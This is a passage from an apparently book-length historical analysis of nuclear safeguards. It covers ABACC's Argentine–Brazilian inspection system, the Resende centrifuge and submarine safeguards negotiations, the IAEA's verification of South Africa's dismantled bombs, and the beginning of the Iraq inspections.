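Participants disagree about who deserves the credit. In 2014 Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina and Orpet Peixoto of Brazil, then ABACC's directors of planning, talked to a historian. In Dunlap (2022), *ABACC to the future*, Fernández says the process began with engineers and technicians, who learned to trust each other before their political leaders did. The Atucha tours of the 1970s support this account, as does Marzo's recollection that the people drafting the accounting system already knew each other from training courses.

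Other evidence supports crediting the presidents. Geisel stopped nuclear cooperation in 1974 with one handwritten sentence, and it did not resume until the governments had settled the river dispute. Alfonsín and Sarney opened plants that no engineer had the authority to show a foreigner. Collor closed the shaft, which the navy's and air force's scientists had no power to do. He and Menem also decided to create an agency that their own experts had not planned.

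The engineers probably affected how quickly and how well the inspections were set up more than whether they happened. They had a workable accounting system ready within about a year of the presidents asking for one, which would have been difficult for strangers. But they had been in contact for sixteen years without producing any inspections.

Pressure from abroad also brought the two sides together. The Brazilian diplomat Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves recalled that Brazil and Argentina sat side by side on the defendants' bench. The United States had put Brazil on a list of suspected proliferators and blocked sales of fast computers to its state oil company, space institute and universities. By 1990 both presidents valued foreign trade and technology more than having an enrichment plant free from inspection.

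The return of democracy, another popular explanation, fits the later steps but can't explain the beginning, because generals signed the agreements of 1979 and 1980.

### How the inspections work

ABACC is a small organisation. A commission of four, two from each country, sets its policy. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians runs it, and the two countries swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. Eleven other people provide administrative support. Dunlap puts the budget at about $5 million a year, which the two countries share equally.

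ABACC's inspectors work part-time. Each government nominates engineers and other specialists from its own nuclear industry, and the commission approves them. ABACC calls them in for particular missions, and they inspect only the other country's plants. During a mission, they answer to the secretariat, not their usual employers.

This gives ABACC inspectors who know the technology well. Fernández contrasted them with IAEA inspectors, who may have to examine equipment they do not know in detail. One risk is that ABACC inspectors will be lenient, because an Argentine who reports a problem in Brazil knows that a Brazilian will soon be visiting Argentina. The two countries could also agree to ignore each other's cheating. IAEA inspectors are the main protection against both dangers, because they have no such reason to overlook problems.

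Like the IAEA, ABACC checks each plant's records against its nuclear material. Each country's authority collects the operators' records and sends them to ABACC, which passes them on to the IAEA. Inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and use radiation detectors to measure what is inside. They also take some samples for chemical analysis. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so a sample from Brazil may go to an Argentine laboratory, or the reverse.

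ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) breaks down a year's work:

| 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Checks of a plant's whole inventory | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Days of work by inspectors | 156 | 387 |

Inspectors spent more than twice as long in Brazil as in Argentina, even though Brazil has half as many facilities. One reason is that Brazil was moving spent fuel into dry storage at its Angra 2 power station, and someone from ABACC had to be there almost continuously from April to September. Over the year, the inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, applied 1,265 seals and wiped surfaces 56 times to check for uranium particles.

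ABACC reports that it carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025 and had 98 inspectors to call on. The material under its control came to 4,780 significant quantities. That total includes natural and low-enriched uranium, as well as plutonium still in spent fuel, so it doesn't mean there were thousands of bombs' worth of ready material. Goldemberg and colleagues list both countries as having no stock of weapons-usable material.

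ABACC and the IAEA usually inspect together. They share cameras, seals and measuring instruments, but each draws its own conclusion. Marzo remembers that IAEA inspectors at first doubted whether ABACC could do technical verification, and that it took about three years to change their minds. The four parties still meet every year, most recently in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

If the secretariat finds a discrepancy, it reports it to the commission. The commission tells the country concerned, which must correct the problem. If the commission decides that a country has broken its commitments, it informs both governments. After a serious breach, the other country may suspend or end the treaty, and it must then notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. ABACC can't punish either country. The IAEA's board can separately report a country to the UN Security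 Council, so the two countries could not simply settle a serious case in private.

Nobody has had to use these procedures for a serious breach. ABACC has reported no violation, and its secretariat found again in 2024 that both countries were keeping their commitments. This record is good evidence about declared material, but weaker evidence of how well the system would handle a real accusation.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

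The system's most public test was a dispute between Brazil and the IAEA. In the early 2000s Brazil was building a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, between Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo, with centrifuges that its navy had developed. It put panels around the machines and would not let IAEA inspectors look behind them. Brazil said it was protecting an original design from industrial spies, and pointed out that inspectors had accepted similar panels at Iperó.

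Critics in the United States suspected that Brazil was hiding foreign technology it had obtained improperly. Others worried more about the precedent, because the IAEA was trying to get into Iran's enrichment plants at the time and Iran could ask why Brazil deserved better treatment.

Inspectors can check what a centrifuge produces without seeing it. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. The plant should turn it into roughly 111 kg of fuel enriched to 4 per cent and 889 kg of waste at 0.3 per cent, which together still contain 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If the operator secretly removes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, the total weight falls by only 0.1 per cent, which a careless inspector might miss. But that kilogram contains 0.9 kg of uranium-235, about an eighth of the plant's total, so inspectors who measure enrichment as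 well as weight would notice.

Their calculation fails if the operator brings in uranium that it never declared, because that uranium appears on neither side of the books. Inspectors have to look for such cheating in other ways:

| How an operator could cheat | How inspectors could find out |
|---|---|
| Remove some of the declared uranium | They weigh the containers and measure the enrichment |
| Enrich undeclared uranium | They look for extra pipes and connections, and arrive unannounced |
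| Rearrange the machines to make weapons-grade uranium | They trace the pipes and wipe surfaces for highly enriched particles |

Most of these checks depend more on the pipes than on the centrifuges. In late 2004 the two sides therefore agreed that Brazil would keep the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections around them. The plant began enriching uranium in 2006. Arrangements like this, in which a state hides certain details but lets inspectors see enough to do their job, are called managed access.

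The compromise eased the conflict between access and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the parts of the plant that Brazil wanted to keep secret were not the ones the inspectors needed to check. But it left the inspectors somewhat worse off, because a full view of the machines would have let them estimate how much the plant could produce and compare that with the amount declared.

ABACC has since made sampling at enrichment plants easier. Inspectors used to collect uranium as a corrosive gas, which is awkward to transport. In 2024 they made the first routine use of a method, developed at ABACC, that captures the gas on alumina pellets.

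### Why they refused the Additional Protocol

Argentina and Brazil have long refused the Additional Protocol. Brazilian governments have argued that the nuclear powers should make progress on disarmament before asking others to accept more inspection. Brazil's navy also wants to protect its centrifuges and its submarine. Argentina has seemed less opposed in principle but has been reluctant to act without Brazil.

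Without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can't draw its broader conclusion that Argentina and Brazil have no undeclared nuclear material. ABACC partly fills the gap. Its inspectors come from the neighbouring country's nuclear industry and would be more likely than most to hear about an odd purchase or a missing colleague. But they work mainly at declared sites, and touring Iperó or auditing its books would not have led anyone to the shaft at Cachimbo.

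Nuclear exporters accepted ABACC as a temporary substitute for the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states set rules for nuclear exports, decided that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology should have the protocol in force or, until then, belong to a regional inspection system approved by the IAEA. Only Argentina and Brazil, ABACC's two members, needed this exception. Both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so the rule partly reflects their ability to block a stricter one.

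### The submarine

Brazil's planned submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, would be nuclear-powered and carry conventional weapons. No country without nuclear weapons has operated such a vessel. Inspectors could not check the fuel while the submarine was at sea, and Brazil does not want them to learn much about the reactor while the submarine is in port.

The standard safeguards agreement can exempt submarine fuel while it is in use. The four-party agreement requires "special procedures" that apply only while the material is used for propulsion. Goldemberg and colleagues consider this stricter because safeguards continue in some form. The agreement leaves that form to be negotiated.

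Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin those negotiations, and made a first proposal in May 2022. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) records the progress since then. Brazil has explained which information it considers secret, and the IAEA has suggested ways to protect it. Work is most advanced on a prototype reactor that Brazil is building on land. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated design information, and inspectors tested a procedure for checking the building without seeing secret information. ABACC has taken part throughout.

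Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in April 2026 that inspectors need a way to confirm that the fuel loaded at departure is still there, unchanged, when the vessel returns. He said Brazil was still going through this process, according to Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper. If Brazil and the IAEA agree on an arrangement, the IAEA's board of governors will consider it. Japan's representative, Shimizu (2025), told the board that the talks had sped up.

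*Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that Brazil's nuclear submarine is now due 13 years behind schedule, in 2038, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The delay gives negotiators more time, but they will need an arrangement for the prototype reactor sooner.

Other states have an interest in the terms. Australia is negotiating its own arrangement for submarines it will get from the United States and Britain, and South Korea formally asked for talks in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, warned in InDepthNews that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements would set precedents for every later case, possibly including Japan's. A loose arrangement would probably do little harm between Argentina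 and Brazil, which trust each other, but it would be more dangerous if a state with worse relations with its neighbours copied it.

Nuclear technology has also returned to Brazilian politics. On a visit to a navy laboratory in August 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defended enrichment for peaceful purposes and promised to speed up the nuclear submarine (Bahia Notícias, *Lula defende enriquecimento de urânio para fins pacíficos e acelera submarino nuclear*). The bomb came up in arguments about national sovereignty during that year's election campaign, and *Bomba, urânio e submarino nuclear* (Silva and Kawaguti, 2026) tries to separate the real plans from the rhetoric. To build a bomb, Brazil would have to break its constitution and several treaties, and either get rid of the Argentine inspectors or deceive them.

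### Could more hostile rivals copy it?

ABACC's officials disagree about whether its system could work elsewhere. Peixoto told Dunlap that parts of it could work even in the Middle East. Fernández doubted that it would work anywhere else, because the trust between Argentine and Brazilian engineers had a particular history. Both thought that founding ABACC had required three things: compatible accounting systems, confidence between the two countries' political and military leaders, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. They also said that states find it much easier to join a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Dunlap counts 114 countries in such zones and two in ABACC.

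Argentina and Brazil had unusual advantages. They were roughly equal, since each could enrich uranium and neither had a bomb. They had no territorial dispute after 1979, and they had argued together against the nuclear powers for years. They now trade about six times as much with each other as India and Pakistan do, according to Goldemberg and colleagues.

Dunlap thinks the model would not suit Israel and Iran or the two Koreas, because in each pair only one side has nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan might be a better match because both have them. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, but neither lets the other inspect them. An Indian-Pakistani agency would also have a different job from ABACC, which checks that no material has gone into explosives. India and Pakistan would have to either exclude their weapons plants from inspection or reveal how much material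 they have made.

The inspectors would be the hardest part to copy. An Argentine engineer in a Brazilian enrichment plant may pick up commercial secrets, but a Pakistani engineer in an Indian plant might also learn something that would help Pakistan bomb the plant. Rivals who opened their data centres to each other would have a similar worry.

Hostile states could more easily borrow the joint secretariat. It gives both sides a place to sort out bookkeeping errors before anyone makes a public accusation, which hostile states would need more than Argentina and Brazil did. They could have neutral inspectors do the measuring and use the secretariat only to examine the results. That would be a much weaker arrangement than ABACC, but two governments that expect to fight each other might accept it.

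## How did inspectors satisfy themselves that South Africa's bombs were gone?

Unlike Argentina and Brazil, South Africa had built nuclear bombs. It completed six and made the uranium for a seventh. Its engineers took the bombs apart in secret, and the government joined the NPT without mentioning them. When the government admitted in March 1993 to having built them, inspectors could examine only recast uranium, broken components and the papers that officials had not destroyed. They had to work out from this evidence whether South Africa had kept any uranium back and whether it could easily build the bombs again.

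### Six bombs and an order to dismantle them

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for use in mining. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the prime minister turned the work towards a small nuclear deterrent in 1974. Stumpf (1995), who headed the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), dates the official change to about 1977. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure.

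The AEC's pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978, and the AEC finished the first bomb in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, built the other five at a site called Circle. All six were simple gun-type devices. Stumpf puts the cost of the whole programme at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million.

The government meant to use the bombs mainly to influence other governments. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny having them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States about the bombs. If no help came, it would announce them publicly or test one underground. The government never went beyond the first of these steps.

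The threat to South Africa was fading by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. A ceasefire was holding in Angola, where South Africa had been fighting Cuban troops, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and the bombs stood in the way. Some American and British officials suspected that his white-minority government also wanted to avoid handing them to the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a free election. South African History Online's *The dismantlement of South Africa's nuclear weapons* (2011) notes that most participants denied this and that the surviving records do not settle it. If the suspicion was right, the government had a strong reason to destroy the bombs thoroughly, which was mildly reassuring.

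| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop making nuclear weapons |
| February 1990 | The pilot enrichment plant closes, and de Klerk orders the bombs dismantled |
| July 1990 | Engineers start on the first bomb |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 6 September 1991 | The last of the bomb uranium reaches the AEC |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa's safeguards agreement takes effect |
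| 30 October 1991 | South Africa declares its nuclear material without mentioning the bombs |
| 17–23 March 1993 | On de Klerk's orders, officials destroy the programme's documents |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the bombs |

### Twenty months of silence

Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to mention the bombs when it joined the NPT. The treaty applies only from the day a state joins, and the declaration had to list material and plants, not abandoned projects. That is probably right legally. But the IAEA's members had asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete, and its inspectors had to do this without knowing what most of the highly enriched uranium had been for.

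Armscor prepared to keep the secret permanently. Workers at Circle took down walls and dug up the concrete floor of the room where they had processed uranium. An Armscor official told the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, that Armscor wanted the room clean enough to plausibly deny that the programme had existed. Armscor moved the uranium to the AEC at night. At first it had soldiers patrol the road, but it withdrew them because they made the neighbours curious.

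The inspectors soon saw through South Africa's silence about its bombs, because the country had declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, far more than its one research reactor could explain. In the oral history published by PNNL, Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, remembered being relieved when de Klerk confessed, because otherwise the inspectors would have had to reveal the bombs themselves. *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* (Dixon, 1993) reported a belief that the United States had threatened to reveal them if South Africa did not. If South Africa confessed because it was about to be exposed, its confession is weaker evidence of honesty than a voluntary one would have been.

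De Klerk was also wrong when he told parliament that South Africa had fully dismantled the bombs before it joined the NPT. The last of their uranium reached the AEC eight weeks after the country joined, and the rest of each weapon was kept for longer. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who was on the IAEA team, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that the bombs stayed in storage at Circle until 1993, intact except for their uranium, in case the government changed its mind. But the Institute for Science and International Security dates the start of their destruction to 1992.

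For more than a year after promising never to acquire nuclear weapons, South Africa still kept most of the parts for six of them. The weapons could not explode because they no longer contained uranium, and from November 1991 IAEA inspectors were checking the uranium that could have refilled them.

### "Every gram"

The most important doubters of South Africa's disarmament were in the country itself. According to Pabian's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995), members of the ANC had argued that joining the NPT was not enough, since Iraq and North Korea had also joined. On the day of de Klerk's speech, the ANC demanded that the government publish its report on the dismantling and say what had happened to "every gram" of its weapons-grade uranium.

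Gary Milhollin, an American specialist on nuclear weapons, estimated that six bombs would have needed 150 kg of enriched uranium, which left 250 kg unexplained. His estimate allows 25 kg per bomb, which is probably too little for a gun-type device, because that design uses uranium inefficiently. The Institute for Science and International Security cites a preliminary estimate that the uranium in seven gun-type bombs would have been enough for 14 of the more efficient implosion type. If an implosion bomb needs about 25 kg, South Africa's seven gun-type bombs would have needed around 350 kg, which would account for most of the uranium Milhollin considered unexplained.

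In September 1979 an American satellite had recorded a double flash, of the kind a nuclear explosion makes, over the ocean south of Africa. The ANC also claimed that this was a joint Israeli and South African test. Stumpf denied any involvement, and according to the IAEA's chronology, South Africa finished its first bomb two months after the flash. If South Africa had exploded a core of its own, that uranium should be missing from its accounts. But the accounts could not show whether South Africa had helped someone else test a bomb.

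Inspectors could not ask about that either. They had agreed in advance not to investigate foreign suppliers and helpers, because trade with South Africa's weapons makers had broken international sanctions and people could have faced prosecution. They had also agreed to leave aside the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley thought both limits reasonable and says they did not prevent the team from reaching its conclusions. The limits did leave some of the ANC's questions unanswered.

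### Balancing the uranium

The IAEA had been checking South Africa's uranium for more than a year before de Klerk disclosed the weapons program. By September 1993 its inspectors had made 22 trips and carried out more than 150 inspections. They could easily weigh and measure the uranium that South Africa showed them, but to find out whether there was more, they had to work out how much enriched uranium the pilot plant had ever produced.

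As in the Resende example, all the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant should leave it in either the enriched product or the waste. Engineers call the share of uranium-235 in a batch its assay. If nothing is missing, then

feed × its assay = product × its assay + waste × its assay

These invented figures balance:

| | Weight | Assay | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 371,000 kg | 0.711% | 2,638 kg |
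| Product | 1,000 kg | 80% | 800 kg |
| Waste | 370,000 kg | 0.4967% | 1,838 kg |

If the operator had secretly kept another 46 kg of product, containing 37 kg of uranium-235, the waste would weigh almost the same as before, but its true assay would be about 0.487 per cent. If the operator's laboratory had recorded 0.497 per cent, the accounts would still balance. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the assay of 370 tonnes of waste could therefore hide 37 kg of uranium-235, about one and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. An equal error in the other direction would make an honest state appear to have lost 37 kg.

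Taking more measurements reduces the total error only if the individual errors are independent. If the waste filled 270 equal cylinders and each reading had its own random error of about 0.01 points, most of the errors would cancel out, leaving a total uncertainty of about 2 kg. But if every reading was too high for the same reason, such as a badly calibrated instrument, the error would stay at 37 kg.

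The real waste was in more than 270 cylinders. Stumpf says it contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did. Because the waste was worth so little, the plant's staff had not mixed each cylinder's contents evenly, so a sample from one part might not match the rest. They also had not analysed the contents as accurately as inspectors would later need.

In September 1992 the IAEA team reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. But its uranium-235 balances showed "apparent discrepancies" at the pilot plant and at a larger plant that had made low-enriched fuel for power reactors. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA report gave no hint of a weapons programme.

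### Fifteen years of logbooks

The team went back four more times to examine the discrepancy at the pilot plant, where South Africa had made its bomb uranium. Luckily, the AEC had kept about 15 years of operating records that its rules allowed it to throw away. Inspectors went through thousands of these records and recalculated the plant's operating history with hand calculators.

The records helped because the plant had not run steadily. Stumpf describes how uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it in August 1979, causing a massive loss of gas and shutting the plant until April 1980. The plant took a long time to reach high enrichment after each start, so it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. For part of 1986 it made reactor fuel instead of bomb uranium. Anyone who assumed it had produced bomb uranium continuously from 1978 to 1990 would have overestimated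 its output by at least two years' worth, and might have concluded that South Africa was hiding the difference.

AEC technical reports explained other losses. Some uranium had reacted chemically with the gas mixture or the plant's materials, so inspectors could not expect all the uranium to turn up in the product or the waste. The discrepancy shrank as they allowed for such losses and checked individual periods of running and shutdown.

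The inspectors also checked South Africa's declaration by calculating how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given when and how it had run. The result was consistent with the declaration. The two methods have different weaknesses; for example, a bad measurement of the waste would distort the uranium-235 balance but not this estimate.

But both methods would fail if the AEC had forged its records. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country, but inspectors took small samples of the paper and ink. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, dated the samples independently, and their results matched the recorded dates. An inspector who had spent months on the logbooks told PNNL that the operators' personal quirks were also convincing, because nobody could have faked them for 15 years.

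Some of the waste took much longer to check. Contaminated filters and other scrap from the plants filled thousands of drums on a hillside. Inspectors wanted to measure a random sample, but the farthest drums were hard to reach. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that work to establish what was in some of this waste went on until 2012.

### Matching the parts to the bombs

Two inspectors happened to be in South Africa when de Klerk spoke, and they visited Circle the next day. Teams of about a dozen followed between April and August 1993. Kelley estimates that checking the weapons took about 30 days of one specialist's time in the field, while reconciling the uranium took hundreds of days.

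Inspectors first traced the uranium from the AEC to Armscor and back. Each organisation had recorded what it sent and received, so inspectors could compare the two sets of records. They concluded that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium it had received and that the material was under safeguards. Wynand Mouton, a retired academic whom de Klerk had appointed as an independent auditor, had also monitored its return. His word alone would not have reassured many doubters, because the government had chosen him.

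Inspectors then checked that South Africa had built only the bombs it admitted to. Circle had kept a logbook for each finished weapon, with the identification numbers of its parts. Inspectors compared the numbers with Armscor's handwritten lists of what it had taken apart and with those stamped on the remaining pieces, and they matched. To invent a history for the programme, Armscor would have had to make all three records agree.

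This check was possible only because Armscor had not destroyed everything. The pieces it had kept, partly as a hedge, became some of the best evidence that it had given up the bombs. Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is to keep evidence until someone can analyse it thoroughly. Iraq had destroyed much of its evidence without keeping proper records, and it suffered the consequences for years.

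The team had to avoid spreading knowledge of how to make a bomb. The IAEA may not pass weapon designs to its staff, most of whom come from countries without nuclear weapons. Kelley, the only IAEA employee with the right security clearance, therefore conducted the interviews that touched on design, with help from a Russian specialist in June. Many of the papers were in Afrikaans, which nobody on the team could read properly. Perricos recruited a Norwegian colleague who had lived in a Dutch-speaking town and could follow Afrikaans, and the two spent about four days cross-checking documents in a vault.

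Nobody had recorded how the AEC's first bomb was taken apart, or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into test devices. South African officials said they had treated this uranium as ordinary metal of little value. Inspectors could therefore say only that nothing suggested a substantial amount of it was missing. They also unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium at a site for test explosions, and concluded that these came from a workshop that had handled both highly enriched uranium and the natural or depleted kind.

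Inspectors also corrected part of the official history. Stumpf said the later bombs followed at an orderly pace of less than one a year. Kelley concluded that engineers had found a serious safety fault in about 1982 and spent years fixing it, so Armscor finished most of the bombs in 1988 and 1989. The correction did not change the total number of bombs, but it suggests that the team was not just repeating what its hosts told it.

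South Africa let the team see every site it asked for, including some with no known link to the programme. Several inspectors had come straight from Iraq and expected lies and obstruction. According to Kelley, both sides had relaxed within a day or two.

### When is a bomb destroyed?

Cutting a gun barrel in half does not stop someone from measuring both halves and making another. The IAEA team therefore needed to define destruction. It settled on three ways in which a part could count as destroyed:

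- Nobody could measure or reproduce its important dimensions.
- Nobody could tell what it had been for.
- Nobody could restore it faster or more cheaply than they could design or build a new one.

The last test is the most generally useful because it measures how much a government that cheated would gain from what is left. If repairing the old part is no quicker than starting again, keeping it gives a future government no advantage.

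Inspectors applied the same idea to the two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari. They considered a shaft unusable once reopening it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one. In July 1993, inspectors watched workers fill the shafts with sand and pour reinforced concrete plugs at several depths.

South Africa did not meet this standard everywhere:

| | What South Africa did with it | What a later government could still use |
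|---|---|---|
| Bomb uranium | Melted it into ingots under safeguards | All of it, if the government was willing to defy inspectors |
| Gun barrels | Cut them up and stored the pieces | Pieces that could serve as models |
| Machine tools | Cleaned them and moved them to civilian work | The tools |
| Test shafts | Filled them with sand and concrete | Nothing of value |
| Documents | Shredded or burned most of them | Whatever engineers remembered or had copied |

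Kelley calls the destruction of the non-nuclear parts haphazard, but he is certain that nobody could have used those bombs again. The team asked for the remaining sensitive pieces, photographs and drawings to be destroyed completely.

Forden (2022), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that disarmament is irreversible only if outsiders have verified it and something prevents the country from starting again. South Africa had done a good deal to meet the second requirement. Under IAEA supervision, it dismantled the part of the pilot plant that had made highly enriched uranium. In 1993 parliament made it a crime for any South African citizen to help develop nuclear weapons. But a gun-type bomb does not need a test, and the people who had built six of them were still alive. Kelley also notes that in 1993 Circle was making magnets of a kind used in enrichment centrifuges, and suspects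 that this work may have benefited the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

The hardest choice was what to do with the documents, because inspectors needed the same papers that a future bomb-maker would want. The team recommended that South Africa keep its remaining records for three months in case of further questions and then destroy them. Perricos described filling large trucks with paper, driving into the desert and burning it. He had been told there were no copies but admitted he could not be sure.

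The IAEA kept its own notes and photographs, but it didn't share them with any member state and later lost most of them. Kelley writes that some turned up in 2008 and that a file clerk then destroyed them. If anyone now questioned the 1993 findings, the agency could not go back to most of the original evidence, and a team facing a similar task elsewhere would have to relearn much of the work.

### The invitation to come back

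South Africa invited the IAEA to return "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason". Perricos wanted this in writing and got a letter. Inspectors could visit any site connected with the old programme and ask to see others case by case, which went well beyond what the safeguards agreement required. A later government could have withdrawn the invitation without breaking any treaty, but this would have alarmed those who relied on it.

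The IAEA used South Africa's invitation for about a decade. Inspectors followed presses and machine tools from the Circle facility to their new owners to check that nobody was using them for weapons. In 2004 they returned to all the main sites, interviewed staff and found the equipment scattered among other industries. The agency then ended the special monitoring. By that time South Africa had accepted the Additional Protocol, so the agency no longer depended on the country's goodwill for wider access.

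### What "reasonable to conclude" leaves open

The IAEA reached a favourable but guarded verdict in September 1993. It wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. The team also found no indication that any sensitive parts of the weapons programme remained in usable form.

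South Africa later gave the agency a ploughshare made from metal that had been part of one of its bombs. In the IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*, Hans Blix explained that his staff had worded their conclusion carefully. The wording showed that they were generally satisfied, but also reflected the "difficulty, indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements" in such work.

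"Consistent" means that the remaining discrepancy was no larger than the uncertainty in the measurements and records, so a small amount of uranium could have gone missing without changing the result. The IAEA has never published the figures, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how small. The ANC had asked for a public accounting of every gram, but the public received only an assurance that experts had checked the amounts.

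There are still good reasons to accept the verdict. Inspectors had checked the declaration against the uranium balance, the plant's capacity, the transfer records and the numbered parts, and a hidden bomb would have to have gone undetected in all four checks. The Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* recommends a similar approach, in which inspectors build a "coherent technical picture" of the whole programme. The ANC took power in 1994 and could then question the officials who had run the programme. It had strong reason to expose a secret stockpile left by the government that had jailed its leaders, but it has never reported finding one.

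The formal process took much longer. According to Kelley, inspectors finished checking the correctness of South Africa's first declaration in 1995. The IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion about South Africa until 2010, 19 years after the first inspection, even though the country had cooperated almost completely.

### The uranium South Africa kept

Awkwardly, the inspectors' success allowed South Africa to keep its weapons-grade uranium, the most important ingredient of its bombs. Before de Klerk's speech, the government had offered to sell the uranium to the United States in return for low-enriched reactor fuel, according to *South Africa*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms and has used some to make medical isotopes.

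A 2015 investigation, summarised by the South African news site BusinessTech, found enough highly enriched uranium for about six bombs in a former silver vault at Pelindaba, the AEC's old headquarters. South Africa had repeatedly refused American requests to give up the uranium.

The safeguards agreement allows South Africa to keep its enriched uranium as long as inspectors can verify it. Kelley observes that Libya, which other governments trusted much less, had to give up even a cylinder of unenriched uranium gas. South Africa's stock therefore partly reflects how much other governments believed it. Keeping the stock also means that South Africa gave up less of what it would need for a bomb than its reputation suggests. A government that wanted a bomb again would need new parts and would have to seize uranium that the IAEA monitors, but it would not have to spend years enriching any.

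### The weapons that nobody inspected

South Africa also developed chemical and biological weapons under Project Coast. It ended the chemical work before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. The biological work had violated a treaty that South Africa ratified in 1975, whereas the nuclear bombs had broken no treaty because South Africa built them before joining the NPT. No international inspectors verified that the chemical or biological work had ended. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, reported on Project Coast in 1998, but a domestic inquiry could not give other countries the kind of technical assurance that the IAEA had given about the nuclear bombs.

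One reason for the difference is that the biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate. There is none for missiles either, so American officials destroyed much of South Africa's missile equipment under a separate deal between the two countries.

Inspectors of a biological programme would also have had no equivalent of the uranium balance. A state needs tonnes of natural uranium and a large plant to make the core of one bomb, and the process leaves waste that inspectors can measure years later, so they can estimate roughly how much bomb uranium is left to find. But a state can regrow a bacterial weapon from a sample small enough to fit in a freezer. Even if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of a country's anthrax, the country could use the missing 1 per cent to replace the rest.

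## Why did inspection fail to reassure the rivals of Iraq and Iran?

Sweden, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all convinced most of the governments that mattered to them that their renunciation was genuine. These successes alone cannot show which measures worked, because states that failed may have used the same ones. Iraq and Iran were both under close inspection, but their rivals still attacked them.

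Iraq underwent the most intrusive inspections of any state so far. Kelley notes that inspectors could enter any facility and question anyone, and that Iraq had no say over the inspectors' nationality. When the United States invaded in 2003, Iraq had not had a nuclear weapons programme for twelve years.

### How Iraq destroyed its weapons and its evidence

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb within six months. The Gulf War ended that effort early in 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA would check the nuclear work, and a new UN body, UNSCOM, would check the rest. Sanctions that cut off most of Iraq's trade would stay until Iraq had complied.

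*Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025) draws on recordings of the Iraqi ruler Saddam Hussein's meetings, which foreign troops captured in 2003. Saddam expected the inspections to be short. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what the UN already knew. During 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved the destruction. To hide one centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and put up a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

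Unlike South Africa, Iraq could offer inspectors little proof of disarmament beyond fragments and the word of officials who had already lied. In November 1995 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that inspectors had established that Iraq made 200 biological bombs, and "we must prove that they have been destroyed". Iraq never fully proved it. Even American investigators who could search the whole country after the 2003 invasion confirmed the destruction of only about 132 of the 157 bombs that Iraq had declared.

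Iraq usually admitted things only once inspectors could prove them, and researchers disagree about why. Pauly found no new evidence in the records for the popular explanation that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran and Israel. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that Iraq was trapped, because new admissions made sanctions less likely to end and denials kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble getting his officials to carry out his policy.

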